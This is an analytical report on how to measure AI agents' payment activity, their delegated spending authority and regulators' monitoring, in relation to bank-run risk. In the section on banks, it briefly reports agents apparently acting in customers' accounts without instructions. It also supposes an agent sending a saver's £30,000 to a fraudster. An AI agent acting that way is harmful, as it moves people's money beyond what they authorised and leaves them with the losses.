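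Sandmark, using Artemis's figures, reports that genuine payments recovered to $32.0m in July 2026, more than six times the November figure. About $29m of the July total before filtering was on Polygon, where the daily number of payments barely changed all month. That pattern looks more like one large automated process than thousands of customers. Polygon was also refunding facilitators' network fees under a $1m programme.

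This recovery probably did not come from agents. Bitquery counted $136.5m of signed payments on Polygon in August, and 64% of that went to a single trading venue. Cryptopolitan put x402 payments on Polygon at $33,633 for the week of 17 August. The total for Polygon depends almost entirely on whether an analyst counts customers' deposits at trading venues as agent payments. On Base, where the counts agree better, Artemis's monthly total has stayed between $1.4m and $2.2m since March. Even the full July figure of $32.0m, or roughly $1m a day, is about a ten-thousandth of €10bn a day.

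### Payments that blockchains do not show

The evidence so far suggests that card payments by agents are small, though they could be much larger without outsiders knowing. After Visa's October 2026 earnings call, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that transactions by agents were still limited, though Visa saw promise in payments between businesses. *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live operation and expected the number to double in the coming months. Forecasters can't estimate payment volume from the number of partners, because a partner could process a million purchases or none.

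Visa's tokens work whether or not a person approves each purchase. In a 2026 report on payment priorities, Visa called autonomous payments the "next frontier", which suggests that a person still approves most purchases. Exceptions include Robinhood customers whose agents can already spend by credit card.

Mastercard was still publicising individual transactions early in the year, including two that extended its pilots to new places (Grant, 2026, *Agentic Commerce Traffic on Coinbase's Protocol Has Yet to Accelerate*). Mastercard's system also allows standing permission, and its Verifiable Intent record links what the user authorised to what the agent did. An auditor with access to these records could separate delegated payments from approved ones.

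Purchases inside AI assistants may already be more common than either, at least in China. Alipay, the Chinese payment app, said in February 2026 that its AI Pay service had handled more than 120 million payments in a week, about six times as many as x402 handled in its best week. Alibaba's Qwen assistant was giving customers free food and drink orders at the time, so the week was not typical. The customer normally confirms the order, so few of these payments would count as agent payments. Purchases through ACP also need the buyer's confirmation.

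India's UPI is closer to real delegation. In October 2025, OpenAI, the payments company Razorpay and UPI's operator announced a pilot of shopping through ChatGPT. One UPI feature behind the pilot lets a customer set money aside for a particular merchant, which can then take several payments from it without asking for a PIN each time. The customer approves the budget, and an agent could choose the purchases. UPI's headline monthly totals combine such payments with all the others, so even rapid growth in them would be hard to see.

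### Ranking the measures

The best measure would be the total that agents are allowed to spend without asking for approval. This is better than measuring what they actually spend, because authority that an agent rarely uses can still matter in a crisis. A corporate treasurer's agent with permission to move £20m might pay out £50,000 on an ordinary day and the whole £20m on the day the company's bank looks weak. The table ranks the measures by how well they track this spending authority.

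| Rank | Measure | What it tracks | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Total spending limits that customers have given agents | How much agents could move without asking | No; payment firms and banks hold parts of it |
| 2 | Value of payments that agents make under standing permission | How much of that authority they use | No |
| 3 | x402 value after screens and agency tests | Small payments that probably come from agents | Yes, as a wide range |
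| 4 | x402 value after removing suspected fakes | Machine payments, including by scripts | Yes, but the filters disagree |
| 5 | Purchases through AI assistants | Shopping habits, since a person usually approves | A few company announcements |
| 6 | Unfiltered number of x402 payments | Activity that costs almost nothing to fake | Yes |
| 7 | Numbers of partners and registered agents | Preparation for agent payments | Yes |

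An authority that wanted the first two measures could ask card networks, banks, payment apps and wallet providers for monthly totals. For each kind of customer, it would need the number of agents with standing permission, their combined spending limits and the total they paid. It would also need a list of the largest individual limits, since a few company agents could have higher combined limits than all shoppers' agents. Separate totals for each AI model supplier would show how many of these agents might react alike. The firms already hold much of this information, because an AP2 mandate or a Verifiable Intent record sets out what an agent was permitted to do.

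For x402, an authority could start with the facilitators. Ling and colleagues identified only 30 on Base, and the largest posted about 64% of the payments. Facilitators often don't know who owns a wallet, so wallet providers would have to report which wallets belong to the same customer. Otherwise a company could appear as 337 separate buyers. Any reporting threshold should apply to a customer's monthly total because, as Hodge points out, individual agent payments fall below almost every value limit that existing controls use.

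Firms should also report how long people take to approve the payments that agents prepare. The count should include payments that customers routinely approve within a second, or the authority will understate how much money agents control.

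## Measuring access to bank accounts and instant payments

Banks and payment firms don't publish how much their customers allow agents to spend. Until they do, a forecaster can look at the account access and payment systems agents would use, which operators do measure. To move a deposit on its own, an agent needs permission to see the account, permission to pay from it and a payment system that delivers the money quickly. Measures of these are early indicators of how much money agents could move, but the access can exist for years before agents use it. British banks, for example, have offered transfers that arrive within seconds since 2008.

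If the agent of the saver with £30,000 tries to switch banks at three in the morning, the most it can move that night is the smallest of four amounts: the balance, the cap the saver has set, the bank's limit on payments started by outside software, and the payment system's limit. If the saver has capped the agent at £500, it can move no more than that, even though the UK's Faster Payments system allows £1m. If the bank refuses payments from outside software, the agent can't move anything. Raising one of these limits lets the agent move more only if that limit was the smallest. For consumers, the smallest is usually the limit on what the agent has permission to pay, so a faster payment system adds little. For the software company's finance chief with $20m to move, it can be the payment system's limit.

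### Seeing an account and paying from it

The UK has one of the longest records of account-access APIs. Open Banking Limited, which runs the standard that the largest banks have to follow, counted 13.3 million active users in March 2025 and more than 15 million that July. Users made about 31 million payments in March 2025, about 70% more than a year earlier and roughly 7% of all Faster Payments. For most of these payments, a person opened their banking app and approved a single amount, for example to pay a tax bill or clear a credit card.

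Variable recurring payments, a smaller category, are much closer to what a delegated agent needs. The customer approves a set of limits once, say £200 per payment and £500 a month, and an outside firm then chooses the amounts and dates. These made up about an eighth of open banking payments in early 2025. The largest banks must offer them free for "sweeping", which means moving money between one person's accounts. A savings agent would do this to get the best rate. But the rules cover payment accounts, which excludes many savings accounts, and most sweeping services follow fixed instructions, so they aren't AI agents. The number of these standing permissions and their combined limits would still be far more useful to a forecaster than the headline count of users.

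In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finished a rule in October 2024 that would have made banks share customers' data with outside apps for free, starting with the largest banks in 2026. Banks sued, the Bureau decided to rewrite the rule, and in October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky stopped the Bureau from enforcing it in the meantime. By then, JPMorgan had persuaded Plaid, the best-known of the firms that connect apps to bank accounts, to pay for access. The original rule would have let an agent see the account and get the details needed to set up a payment, but it gave outside software no general right to start payments from inside the account. The rule's return would therefore be weaker evidence that agents can make payments than it sounds.

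Fees for account data could affect who uses agents. If a bank charges one cent per request and an agent checks the account every hour, the fees come to about $88 a year. A saver who moves $30,000 from a 1% account to a 4% account gains $900 a year, far more than the fees, but a saver who moves $2,000 gains only $60 and would lose money overall. Fees of this size would cut the number of agents a good deal, but agents could still move most of the money they might have moved without the fees.

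EU negotiators agreed on new payment rules in November 2025, which will take effect after a long transition. The rules require banks to remove obstacles that outside payment firms have complained about, and to give customers a dashboard for viewing and withdrawing the permissions they have granted. To run the dashboards, banks will need an up-to-date list of who can access each account. Regulators could get much of the missing data on permissions by asking banks for totals from these lists.

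### Fast payments and their limits

The table gives figures from the operators of four instant payment systems. The average payment is the value divided by the number.

| System | Period | Payments | Value | Average payment | Usual limit per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedNow (US) | April to June 2025 | 2.1m | $246bn | About $115,000 | $10m since November 2025 |
| RTP (US) | April to June 2025 | 107m | $481bn | About $4,500 | $10m since February 2025 |
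| Pix (Brazil) | 2025 | About 80bn | About R$35tn | About R$440 | Set by banks, with lower limits at night |
| UPI (India) | 2025 | About 228bn | About ₹300tn | About ₹1,300 | ₹100,000, higher for some purposes |

RTP belongs to a company owned by large US banks and competes with FedNow. Together they carried about 3% as much value as ACH, the older US network for salaries and bills, and about 1% as many payments. Pix handles about half of all payments in Brazil by number. UPI accounts for more than four-fifths of India's digital payments by number but less than a tenth by value, because companies still send large sums through other systems.

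For bank runs, limits on payment size matter more than the number of payments. FedNow handles far fewer payments than India's UPI, but the finance chief's agent could use it to send $20m in two payments if both banks allowed payments of that size. Many banks set much lower limits. An agent in India would need 200 ordinary UPI payments to move ₹20m, which is worth perhaps a hundredth as much as $20m.

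Brazil's central bank has gone further and limited Pix payments made at night or from unregistered devices. By default, individuals can send only R$1,000, less than $200, between 8 p.m. and 6 a.m. Customers can send only R$200 at a time and R$1,000 a day from a phone or computer they haven't registered with their bank. The central bank wrote these rules to deter robbers and fraudsters, but they would also stop a savings agent that tried to empty an account overnight from an unregistered server. A forecaster who looked only at Pix's size would miss these limits.

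In the euro area, the law has driven much of the recent growth in instant payments. Banks had to be able to receive them from January 2025 and send them from October 2025, and they can't charge more for them than for ordinary transfers. The SEPA Instant scheme, which sets the common rules for these payments, dropped its €100,000 limit that October. Instant payments were already about a fifth of euro credit transfers by number in early 2025.

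Growth in the value of instant payments can be a poor indicator of agent use, as RTP shows. In 2024 the system carried 343 million payments worth $246bn, an average of about $700. Its operator raised the payment limit from $1m to $10m in February 2025, and in the second quarter alone the system carried $481bn. The average payment had risen more than sixfold, mostly because companies could now use RTP for payments above the old limit.

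Agents' payments can also go undetected in large totals. If agents had started one UPI payment in a thousand in 2025, they would have made about 228 million payments, more than x402 has ever handled. That would have been only 0.4% of the year's growth in UPI payments, too little to detect in the monthly figures.

### Banks that keep agents out

Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an October article for Axios, that large US banks were finding outside AI agents in customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' rules forbid. Some agents had phoned call centres, and some seemed to be acting without the user's instructions. Bankers told Mills they often couldn't tell whether a customer had authorised an agent.

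Barr's November speech left unclear whether the unverified agents in retail accounts belonged to thieves or to customers. If Madison Mills's sources are right, most belonged to customers, and the banks were seeing early demand for delegating tasks to agents, along with some real malfunctions. The evidence is thin. Reuters could not immediately verify her report, and Morgan Stanley, which blocks outside agents, said it had not seen any rogue agents on its platforms.

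JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo have also restricted or blocked outside agents (Daly, *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, 2026). JPMorgan's finance chief said the bank blocks some services that use shared logins to let agents move money, and the bank says it is working on a safer form of access (EconoTimes, *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money*, 2026). Most banks already allow read-only access or are moving towards it. A read-only agent could still alert the saver to bad news overnight, but it couldn't make the transfer.

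The US broker Charles Schwab may have the most useful number, a daily count of the agents it has blocked. Its chief executive, Richard Wurster, who receives the count, said it was "not many because I think people aren't using it in that way", according to Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). The count misses agents that pass for human customers, and it will rise if the firm improves its detection, even if demand stays the same. But it measures attempts to use agents on real accounts, which transfer totals can't do. If Schwab and the large banks published such counts monthly and noted any changes in how they detect agents, forecasters would have an early measure of demand in the US, where banks are most restrictive.

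A bank can also lift a block much faster than it can build a payment system. Several executives told Madison Mills that customers will want agents and that banks need a middle ground. Once JPMorgan's safer route is ready, the bank could open it to a large part of its customer base in one release. Access in the United States may therefore stay near zero for a few years and then jump, and a trend line fitted to those years would miss the jump.

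### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Suppose the saver's agent misreads a headline and sends £30,000 to a fraudster's account. The saver had told it to move money out of any bank that looked weak, but never approved this payment or recipient. Existing rules don't make clear who bears the loss.

US rules on electronic transfers protect consumers against unauthorised payments, but generally not if the customer gave the login to whoever made the payment, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop. A banker in the Dunya News report made the same point about customers who had shared their credentials with agents. JPMorgan's executives have said such customers could be liable. According to *AI Agent Liability*, a blog post by Inteligencia (2026), Citi, PNC and Citizens now tell customers that they are liable. The rules were written with a person in mind, such as a relative who borrows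 a bank card, and courts have yet to settle how far they apply to software that goes beyond its instructions.

In the UK and the EU, the obstacle comes earlier because banks usually have to check two separate proofs of identity, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint, before an electronic payment. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, so unless an exemption or a standing permission covers the payment, a person has to take part and it no longer counts as an agent payment. The UK Treasury's question about whether existing ideas of consent still work for AI is partly about this requirement.

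Fewer customers will delegate to agents if they have to bear the losses, and banks will have a strong reason to keep agents out if the losses fall on them instead. AI suppliers could take on part of the loss, which would suit both customers and banks, but the suppliers would presumably want a say in what the agents may do. For a forecaster, a change in who bears the losses is more informative than another year of growth in instant payments, because it changes the incentives of banks and customers.

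Proof of identity could ease the problem but not solve it. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November officials on opposite sides of the world asked how a firm can tell whether a customer's agent is authorised to move money. Two industry leaders told a conference that banks designed their fraud and identity checks for human customers (Pape, *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, 2026). The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for logging in without passwords, is working with other standards bodies on digital credentials that people can store and share. An agent could then identify a verified person who had authorised it to do particular things within set limits.

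Progress on digital identity varies widely by country. Sweden and Norway already have bank-issued digital identities, and Singapore has a national one. EU countries are supposed to offer citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, and banks should accept it by 2027, though Daly reports that the European Commission doubts every country will meet the deadline. The United States has left the matter to the states, a handful of which offer driving licences on a phone. Even a perfect credential would prove only who gave the agent its authority and what that authority covered. It would not show that the agent had understood the instruction, so it would not have prevented the saver's £30,000 loss.

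### How many people would delegate

The FCA's survey of 5,026 UK adults, carried out in April 2026, also asked about specific tasks. Each person saw one of five tasks at three levels of autonomy. Yonder's *AI Consumer Research* gives the shares who would definitely or probably use each service if it were available now:

| Task | AI recommends | AI acts with permission each time | AI acts alone within set rules |
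|---|---|---|---|
| Moving money between own accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| Switching financial products | 39% | 31% | 21% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Borrowing and credit | 35% | 31% | 21% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |

Moving money was the least popular task at every level, but its description was mostly about overdrafts and bills. The saver's agent is closer to the product-switching task, which covered savings accounts with better rates and let the AI make the switch by itself. For deposits, 16% to 21% is a fair reading of what people said.

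Across all five tasks, 20% said they would use AI that acts alone, but only 4% said "definitely" and the other 16% said "probably". In response to a separate question, 13% said they would give an AI real-time access to their banking and financial data. Of the people who already used AI for personal finance, 14% had given it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. They make up about 2% of everyone surveyed, including people whose AI can only read their data. For the next year or two, 2% to 4% is therefore a better starting point for a forecast than 20%.

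Willingness to use AI that acts alone also falls with age, from about 30% of people aged 25 to 34 to 7% of those aged 75 or over. Older people tend to have more savings, so the share of deposits that agents control would probably be smaller than the share of depositors who use them. Willingness rises with income, but this would offset the effect of age only slightly. In households with more than £100,000 a year, 25% of people would use such AI, compared with 14% in households below £15,000.

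The people most willing to let AI act for them may be the least careful about it. Yonder split regular AI users by whether they trusted AI to admit when it doesn't know something and to avoid misleading them. Of those who did, 51% were likely to use AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of those who did not. The trusting group was also more likely to believe that someone would handle a complaint if AI advice went wrong. If early users overestimate their protection, a few widely reported losses could slow adoption for a time. Clear rules on who pays for losses could speed adoption. When asked what would make them more likely to use AI for their finances, 32% of people chose "clear rules protecting me if something went wrong", the most popular answer. Another 24% said that none of the suggestions would persuade them.

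Sheldon Mills, whose review commissioned the survey, similarly thinks agents could continuously move money between providers if enough consumers delegated to them, but only if trust frameworks were in place first.

### Two countries compared

Suppose two countries each have £1tn of bank deposits, and in both of them customers who hold 5% of the money would like an agent to manage it. In country A, banks must accept payments from authorised software, and transfers arrive in seconds. In country B, banks block most agents and transfers take a day or more. The amount agents could move overnight is

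deposits × share that customers want to delegate × share of it that agents can pay from × share that the payment system can deliver by morning.

If agents in A can pay from 60% of the money and deliver 80% of that by morning, they could move £24bn. If the shares in B are 10% and 20%, agents there could move only £1bn, even though customers in both countries want the same thing.

The first useful sign would also differ. In A, it would be growth in standing permissions, because a customer has to grant one before an agent can pay. Payment totals would rise later and would still be hard to interpret. In B, there are few permissions to count, so the first sign would be a rise in the number of agents that banks turn away. A forecaster who tracked permissions in B would see no growth until banks began accepting agents.

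To see how much such signs should change a forecast, suppose a forecaster puts the chance that agents will control a tenth of the uninsured deposits at some large bank by the end of 2030 at 10% for A and 3% for B. The forecaster estimates how likely a sign would be if the event were going to happen and how likely it would be if it were not, then divides the first probability by the second and multiplies the odds by that ratio. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, so a sign with a ratio of 4 makes the odds 4 to 9, or about 31%. The probabilities in the table are rough guesses, and each row starts from the original forecast.

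| Country | News in the coming year | Chance if the event is on its way | Chance if it is not | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Instant payments grow by a third | 95% | 90% | 10% | 10.5% |
| A | Standing permissions for software to pay from business accounts triple | 60% | 15% | 10% | 31% |
| B | An instant payment system opens, but banks still block agents | 20% | 15% | 3% | 4% |
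| B | Banks turn away ten times as many agents | 60% | 30% | 3% | 6% |
| B | A new law makes banks accept payments from authorised software | 30% | 10% | 3% | 8% |

Instant payments in A would probably keep growing whether or not agents spread, so another year of strong growth barely changes the forecast. The law in B is much better evidence, but B's forecast is still below A's starting point because banks would need time to build the connections and customers to trust them.

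I would be wary of the 3% for B because it assumes that a bank that blocks consumers' agents blocks everyone's. Large banks already sell companies direct connections that let treasury software send payments from the companies' accounts, and a treasurer could have an AI agent use one without sharing a password. The money in those accounts is mostly uninsured. A supervisor in B could learn more from asking the ten largest banks how many of these clients let software release payments without a person's approval, and up to what amount, than from any statistic on consumer access.

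## What financial authorities measure and say

Supervisors already ask financial firms about AI, but not often, and mostly about the firms' own use of it. In early 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its members how they track AI and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on adoption, usually by surveying firms. Fewer than half collected it every year, and none more often. Just over half of the authorities with such data published even the totals.

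Infrequent surveys can miss most of a rapid rise. Suppose that in October 2026, 2% of firms have agents that can make payments, and that the share doubles every six months. It would reach 8% in October 2027 and 32% in October 2028. An authority that surveys every year would record all three figures. One that surveys every two years, as the UK does, would record only 2% and 32%.

### The FSB's indicators

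The FSB published these findings in October 2025 with a list of indicators that authorities could use. Direct indicators measure the thing itself, such as the number of firms that use AI to trade, while proxy indicators measure something that should move with it, such as the number of AI specialists that firms hire. The FSB applies these labels to adoption and market correlation, and the table also applies them to the FSB's supplier indicators.

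| Subject | Direct indicators | Proxy indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Inventories of AI uses by activity, type of AI and importance; share of firms that use AI, by size, use and model | AI patent applications; AI-related jobs; spending on technology and research |
| Dependence on suppliers | Share of AI applications that come from outside; incidents at AI suppliers; registers of critical AI services; number of critical services that depend on one supplier; number of systemically important firms that use outside AI in critical operations | Price and performance of rival services, as a guide to how easily a firm could switch |
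| Market correlation | None available | Number of firms that use each popular model or data source; statistical links between AI use and price swings; how autonomously AI acts in key markets |

A full inventory of AI uses would come closest to what a forecaster of agent adoption needs. The FSB suggests listing agentic AI as a separate type, so an authority could look up how many firms use agents in payments and how many of those uses are critical. But each use would take up one line, whether the agent can pay out £500 or £500m.

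Proxies for AI adoption can mislead, as in the FSB's example of patents. The largest US banks filed more than 1,400 AI-related patent applications in ten years. AI's share of all their applications grew for most of that time, then levelled off in the last three years. Generative AI spread through finance in those three years, and the proportion of UK firms using AI rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024. A forecaster who watched only patents would have concluded that adoption had stalled. A likely reason for the difference is that banks now buy models that others have invented.

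The most frequent data the FSB describes come from the US Census Bureau, which asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI to produce goods or services and whether they plan to in the next six months. In 2025 securities and investment firms were more likely to use it than lenders or insurers, but lenders were catching up quickly. The survey unevenly covers the largest institutions, which matter most for systemic risk. It also can't distinguish a bank that summarises emails with AI from one that lets an agent manage its cash.

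The worst gap in what authorities measure is market correlation. Authorities would like measures of how AI models interact, or stress tests that include them, but the Financial Stability Board (FSB) reported that neither was available. The FSB has found little evidence so far that AI makes markets move together, but this is weak reassurance because few of its members look for such evidence. It had already noted in 2017 that this would be hard to monitor.

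Counting the firms that use each model is the most practical proxy for concentration, but the count should be weighted by the money each firm manages. Suppose 40 of 100 funds trade with agents built on model A, 30 on model B and 30 on model C. The chance that two funds picked at random share a model is about 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3², or 34%. But if the users of model A manage 80% of the money and the other two groups manage 10% each, the chance that two pounds picked at random depend on the same model is 66%. An unweighted count would therefore understate the concentration by about half.

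The effect on joint selling is smaller than that suggests, because different models also resemble each other. Begin and colleagues' correlations are 0.68 for one shared model and 0.40 for different models. These give an average correlation of about 0.50 if every fund has the same amount of money, and 0.58 if the users of model A have most of it. Funds' borrowing could easily matter more than that difference.

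The FSB also mentions a cheaper method that doesn't require firms to report anything. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) compared share trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times, and found that trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices were all linked to the outages. An authority could do the same with payments. If a large model supplier went down for two hours and transfers from business accounts fell by 3%, the drop would give a rough estimate of how much payment activity depended on the supplier's software. Outages may be more likely on busy days, when markets are also unusual, so one outage would be weak evidence, though data from twenty might be informative.

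Nothing on this list covers savers who connect an AI company's agent to a bank account, and the EU's registers of technology contracts have the same gap. FSB members also say they struggle to monitor AI providers outside financial regulation. An authority could therefore adopt the whole list and still have no figure for the deposits that customers' agents control.

Authorities that the FSB interviewed prefer to keep their rules technology-neutral and to use existing frameworks unless AI makes new ones necessary. A regulator worried about agents might therefore change the rules for all withdrawals without mentioning AI. A forecaster who searches official documents for the word "agent" would miss that change.

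### What UK firms told their regulators

The most detailed official figures on agents come from the fourth joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 105 of them completed the full version, which included detailed questions on agents. The well-known percentages come from those 105 firms.

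The regulators asked about four degrees of autonomy, and their wording matters:

| Type of agent | What it may do | Share of the 105 firms | Approximate number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Informs a person who decides | 80% | 84 |
| Action within rules | Carries out actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 |
| Conditional autonomy | Acts, but needs human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 |
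| Broad autonomy | Starts and carries out actions with limited human involvement in real time | 2% | 2 |

The 2% may leave out some firms with delegated agents, because a delegated agent can work under strict limits. A treasury agent that may pay approved suppliers up to £50,000 without asking anyone would probably count as acting within predefined rules, which would put it in the 46% group. But that group is far too broad to use instead, because the agents firms use most are for coding and office productivity, and it also includes agents that file software updates under set rules.

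The best figure for forecasting systemic risk is less well known. No more than 9% of the firms (nine at most) were using agents, or expected to within a year (by about October 2027), for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. By comparison, 16% used agents to communicate with customers, and 34% did or planned to.

Each firm counts equally in the percentages, so the nine could be small investment firms or include several of the largest banks. If four firms instead of two reported broad autonomy in 2028, the share would double, but replacing two firms in the sample could have the same effect without any change in adoption. The regulators present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, and warn that changes in respondents and questions limit comparisons with earlier years.

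Comparing the 2024 and 2026 figures for autonomy is especially risky because both happen to be 2%. In the 2024 survey, the regulators reported that 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions, while the 2026 figure is the share of firms with broadly autonomous agents. Because one is a share of uses and the other a share of firms, they can't show whether autonomy has grown.

The headline figure of 80% will soon stop being useful. Another 14% of firms planned to introduce agents within a year, which would bring the total to 94% and leave it little room to rise, even if firms give their agents much more authority.

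The survey also found that outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among the systems that firms rated highly material, the suppliers' share rose from 35% to 53%. That increase is three times as large in percentage points, which is why the FSB's indicators for critical services are preferable to a plain count. The top three cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships, up from 73% two years earlier. Some of the change may come from labeling, because the FSB found that some firms call a bought model that they have modified "third-party" and others call it "internally developed".

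While 94% of the firms had AI policies or standards covering the whole firm, only about half reported continuous monitoring, and about half carried out periodic reviews. A firm that doesn't monitor its agents may not notice when a supplier's update changes how they behave, and may give a regulator the wrong answer about what they can do.

### Why industry surveys find more autonomy

Industry surveys seem to show much wider use of autonomous agents than the 2% in the UK survey. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, reported in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed AI agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Together, these figures imply that about 58% of all firms had given agents autonomy.

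Much of the gap disappears when "autonomy" means the same thing in both surveys. Firms in the UK survey could report several kinds of agent, so the share with an agent that could take some action depends on how much the groups overlap. The share was 46% if every firm reporting conditional or broad autonomy also reported agents that act within rules, and 70% if none did. The Cloud Security Alliance's 58% lies between the two. The samples differ, so the match may be partly luck, but the two surveys could easily describe the same kinds of agent.

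The answers probably also depend on who is asking. A firm that tells its supervisor it has broadly autonomous agents can expect more questions, whereas a technology manager filling in an industry survey may be glad to look advanced. Both can answer honestly and still differ, because most agents could fit under two labels.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published in April 2026 by CCAF, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, describes AI as becoming "a central, structural component" of finance. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, appears to cover the same survey. It reports that more than half of firms were experimenting with agents and about 21% had moved beyond pilots. Burges Salmon thinks the 21% are mostly fintechs, young technology-based financial companies. These firms use products with regulatory rules and risk limits built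 in, which makes it easier to trust an agent with a narrow, repetitive task.

The UK regulators found more firms with agents than the global survey did, even though the UK figures on autonomy look low. Timing explains some of the difference, since the global results came out six months earlier, and so does geography, since firms with mature AI systems are mostly in rich countries. The UK figure also includes firms whose only agents help staff write code.

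A better question would avoid the word "autonomy". As with payment firms, a regulator could ask for spending limits, in this case the largest sum an AI agent could have paid or traded in the past month without a person approving it. Several FSB members recommended cutting surveys to a few valuable questions, and one authority with a very high response rate credited its simple questions.

### A scale for official statements

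With so little data, forecasters rely heavily on what officials say. A new reporting requirement reveals much more about an authority's expectations than a sentence in a speech, partly because the sentence takes almost no effort, while the requirement takes up staff time and annoys banks. An authority is more likely to accept those burdens if it expects the risk to grow.

The six steps below go roughly from cheapest to most expensive. The example throughout is deposits that agents control.

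| Step | What it would look like for these deposits | Nearest example by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | An official names the risk in a speech or letter | Many |
| Dedicated analysis | An official or economist works out how agents could speed up a run | Barr's November speech |
| Guidance | The authority tells banks how it expects them to check and limit agents | The FCA's page on agentic AI |
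| Regular data collection | Banks report each quarter how much agents could withdraw | The UK's two-yearly survey, which counts firms and not money |
| Stress test | Banks show that they could survive a day on which agents withdraw most of what they control | None known; Project Logos simulates markets, without real banks |
| Binding rule | Banks must hold more cash against these deposits | None known |

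An authority's place on the scale means little without knowing the strongest step it can take. Guidance is close to the most that the FSB can do alone, while the Financial Policy Committee can do much more than mention a topic. The steps can also come out of order. In January 2026, before any UK regulator had regular data on how much money agents control, the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged regulators to run stress tests designed around AI.

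The FSB has moved slowly from analyzing AI to recommending practices to firms. It published analyses of AI in finance in 2017 and 2024, the second of which called on authorities to improve their monitoring. The 2025 indicators followed. In June 2026, the FSB (2026) offered firms a "menu" of 12 sound practices that they "could apply" in governing AI. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), a guide by the law firm Skadden, explains that the practices consolidate regulators' existing expectations and do not create international standards, though Skadden expects them to influence supervisors.

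That was a consultation version. The FSB released the final report in mid-October, and it still contains 12 practices, according to Lai (2026), *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*. Business Quarter's summary says they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management.

This guidance covers every kind of AI inside financial firms, so a bank could follow all 12 practices with a fraud-detection model and no agents. It was also predictable in June that the consultation would lead to a final version. For both reasons, publication in October should hardly have changed a forecast about agents. It may improve later data, however. Skadden advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI, and firms that do so will be able to answer the next survey more accurately.

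The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on 23 November, is narrower and therefore more informative. It sets out what the regulator expects of those who want to develop or deploy agentic AI products in financial services. It addresses financial firms as well as technology providers and social media platforms, which the UK's survey does not cover. Its publication suggests that the FCA expects such products soon, but does not show how much money people will trust them with.

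### What each body has said about timing

The table lists the main official statements in date order, with what each implies about timing. "Analysis" means a dedicated analysis.

| Date | Body | Statement | Step | What it says about timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | FSB | Report on AI in financial services | Analysis | Correlations between AI models would be hard to monitor |
| November 2024 | FSB | Report on AI and financial stability | Analysis | Firms apparently made limited use of generative AI in critical functions "so far" |
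| October 2025 | FSB | Report on monitoring AI | Analysis | Adoption "could be both extensive and rapid" |
| April 2026 | Financial Policy Committee | View in the Bank of England's reply to Parliament | Mention, with a request for more work | Risks "likely to increase, potentially rapidly" |
| June 2026 | BIS | Project Logos | Analysis | Work under way, no results |
| June 2026 | Sarah Breeden, Bank of England | Speech at Sintra | Analysis | AI could amplify volatility when markets are under strain |
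| August 2026 | FSB | Letter to the G20 | Mention | Markets "remain vulnerable" to a disorderly fall |
| September 2026 | Bundesbank | *Agentic Payments* | Analysis | Agent payments have a low market share so far |
| October 2026 | FSB | Final version of the 12 practices | Guidance | For firms to apply as they adopt AI |
| October 2026 | Bank of England and FCA | Fourth AI survey | Regular data collection | At most 9% of firms expect to use agents for sensitive tasks within a year |
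| 16 November 2026 | Michael Barr, Federal Reserve | Speech in Milan | Analysis | Runs might "unfold in minutes" |
| 18 November 2026 | ECB | *Financial Stability Review* | Analysis | Markets could fall if AI adoption disappoints |
| 23 November 2026 | FCA | Page on agentic AI | Guidance | For products that firms want to develop or deploy |
| 26 November 2026 | Financial Policy Committee | *Financial Stability Report* | Analysis | Use of agents in systemically important functions is limited |

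None of the timing claims in the last column is a forecast of the year when agents will become systemically relevant. Barr's "minutes" describe how long a run might last once agents are common, though a headline could easily misreport them as how soon the danger will arrive. The Bundesbank's "low" and the Financial Policy Committee's "limited" describe the present. The only figure with a deadline comes from the UK survey, in which firms said what they expected to do in the next year.

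The Committee has said the most about how the risks may change. In its reply to Parliament, the Bank of England said the Committee thought the risks were likely to grow because more financial firms intended to deploy advanced AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) gives 16 April as the reply's publication date. Business Quarter reports that in November the Committee still judged present use to be limited but wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority and independence. The Committee also asked who compensates customers when an automated transaction goes wrong.

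"Potentially rapidly" is compatible with almost any date. The phrase would seem equally prescient if agents reached a tenth of a large bank's uninsured deposits in 2028 or in 2035 after a sudden jump. It is a reason to doubt forecasts that assume a slow, steady climb. A forecaster might therefore widen the range of possible dates without moving its middle much.

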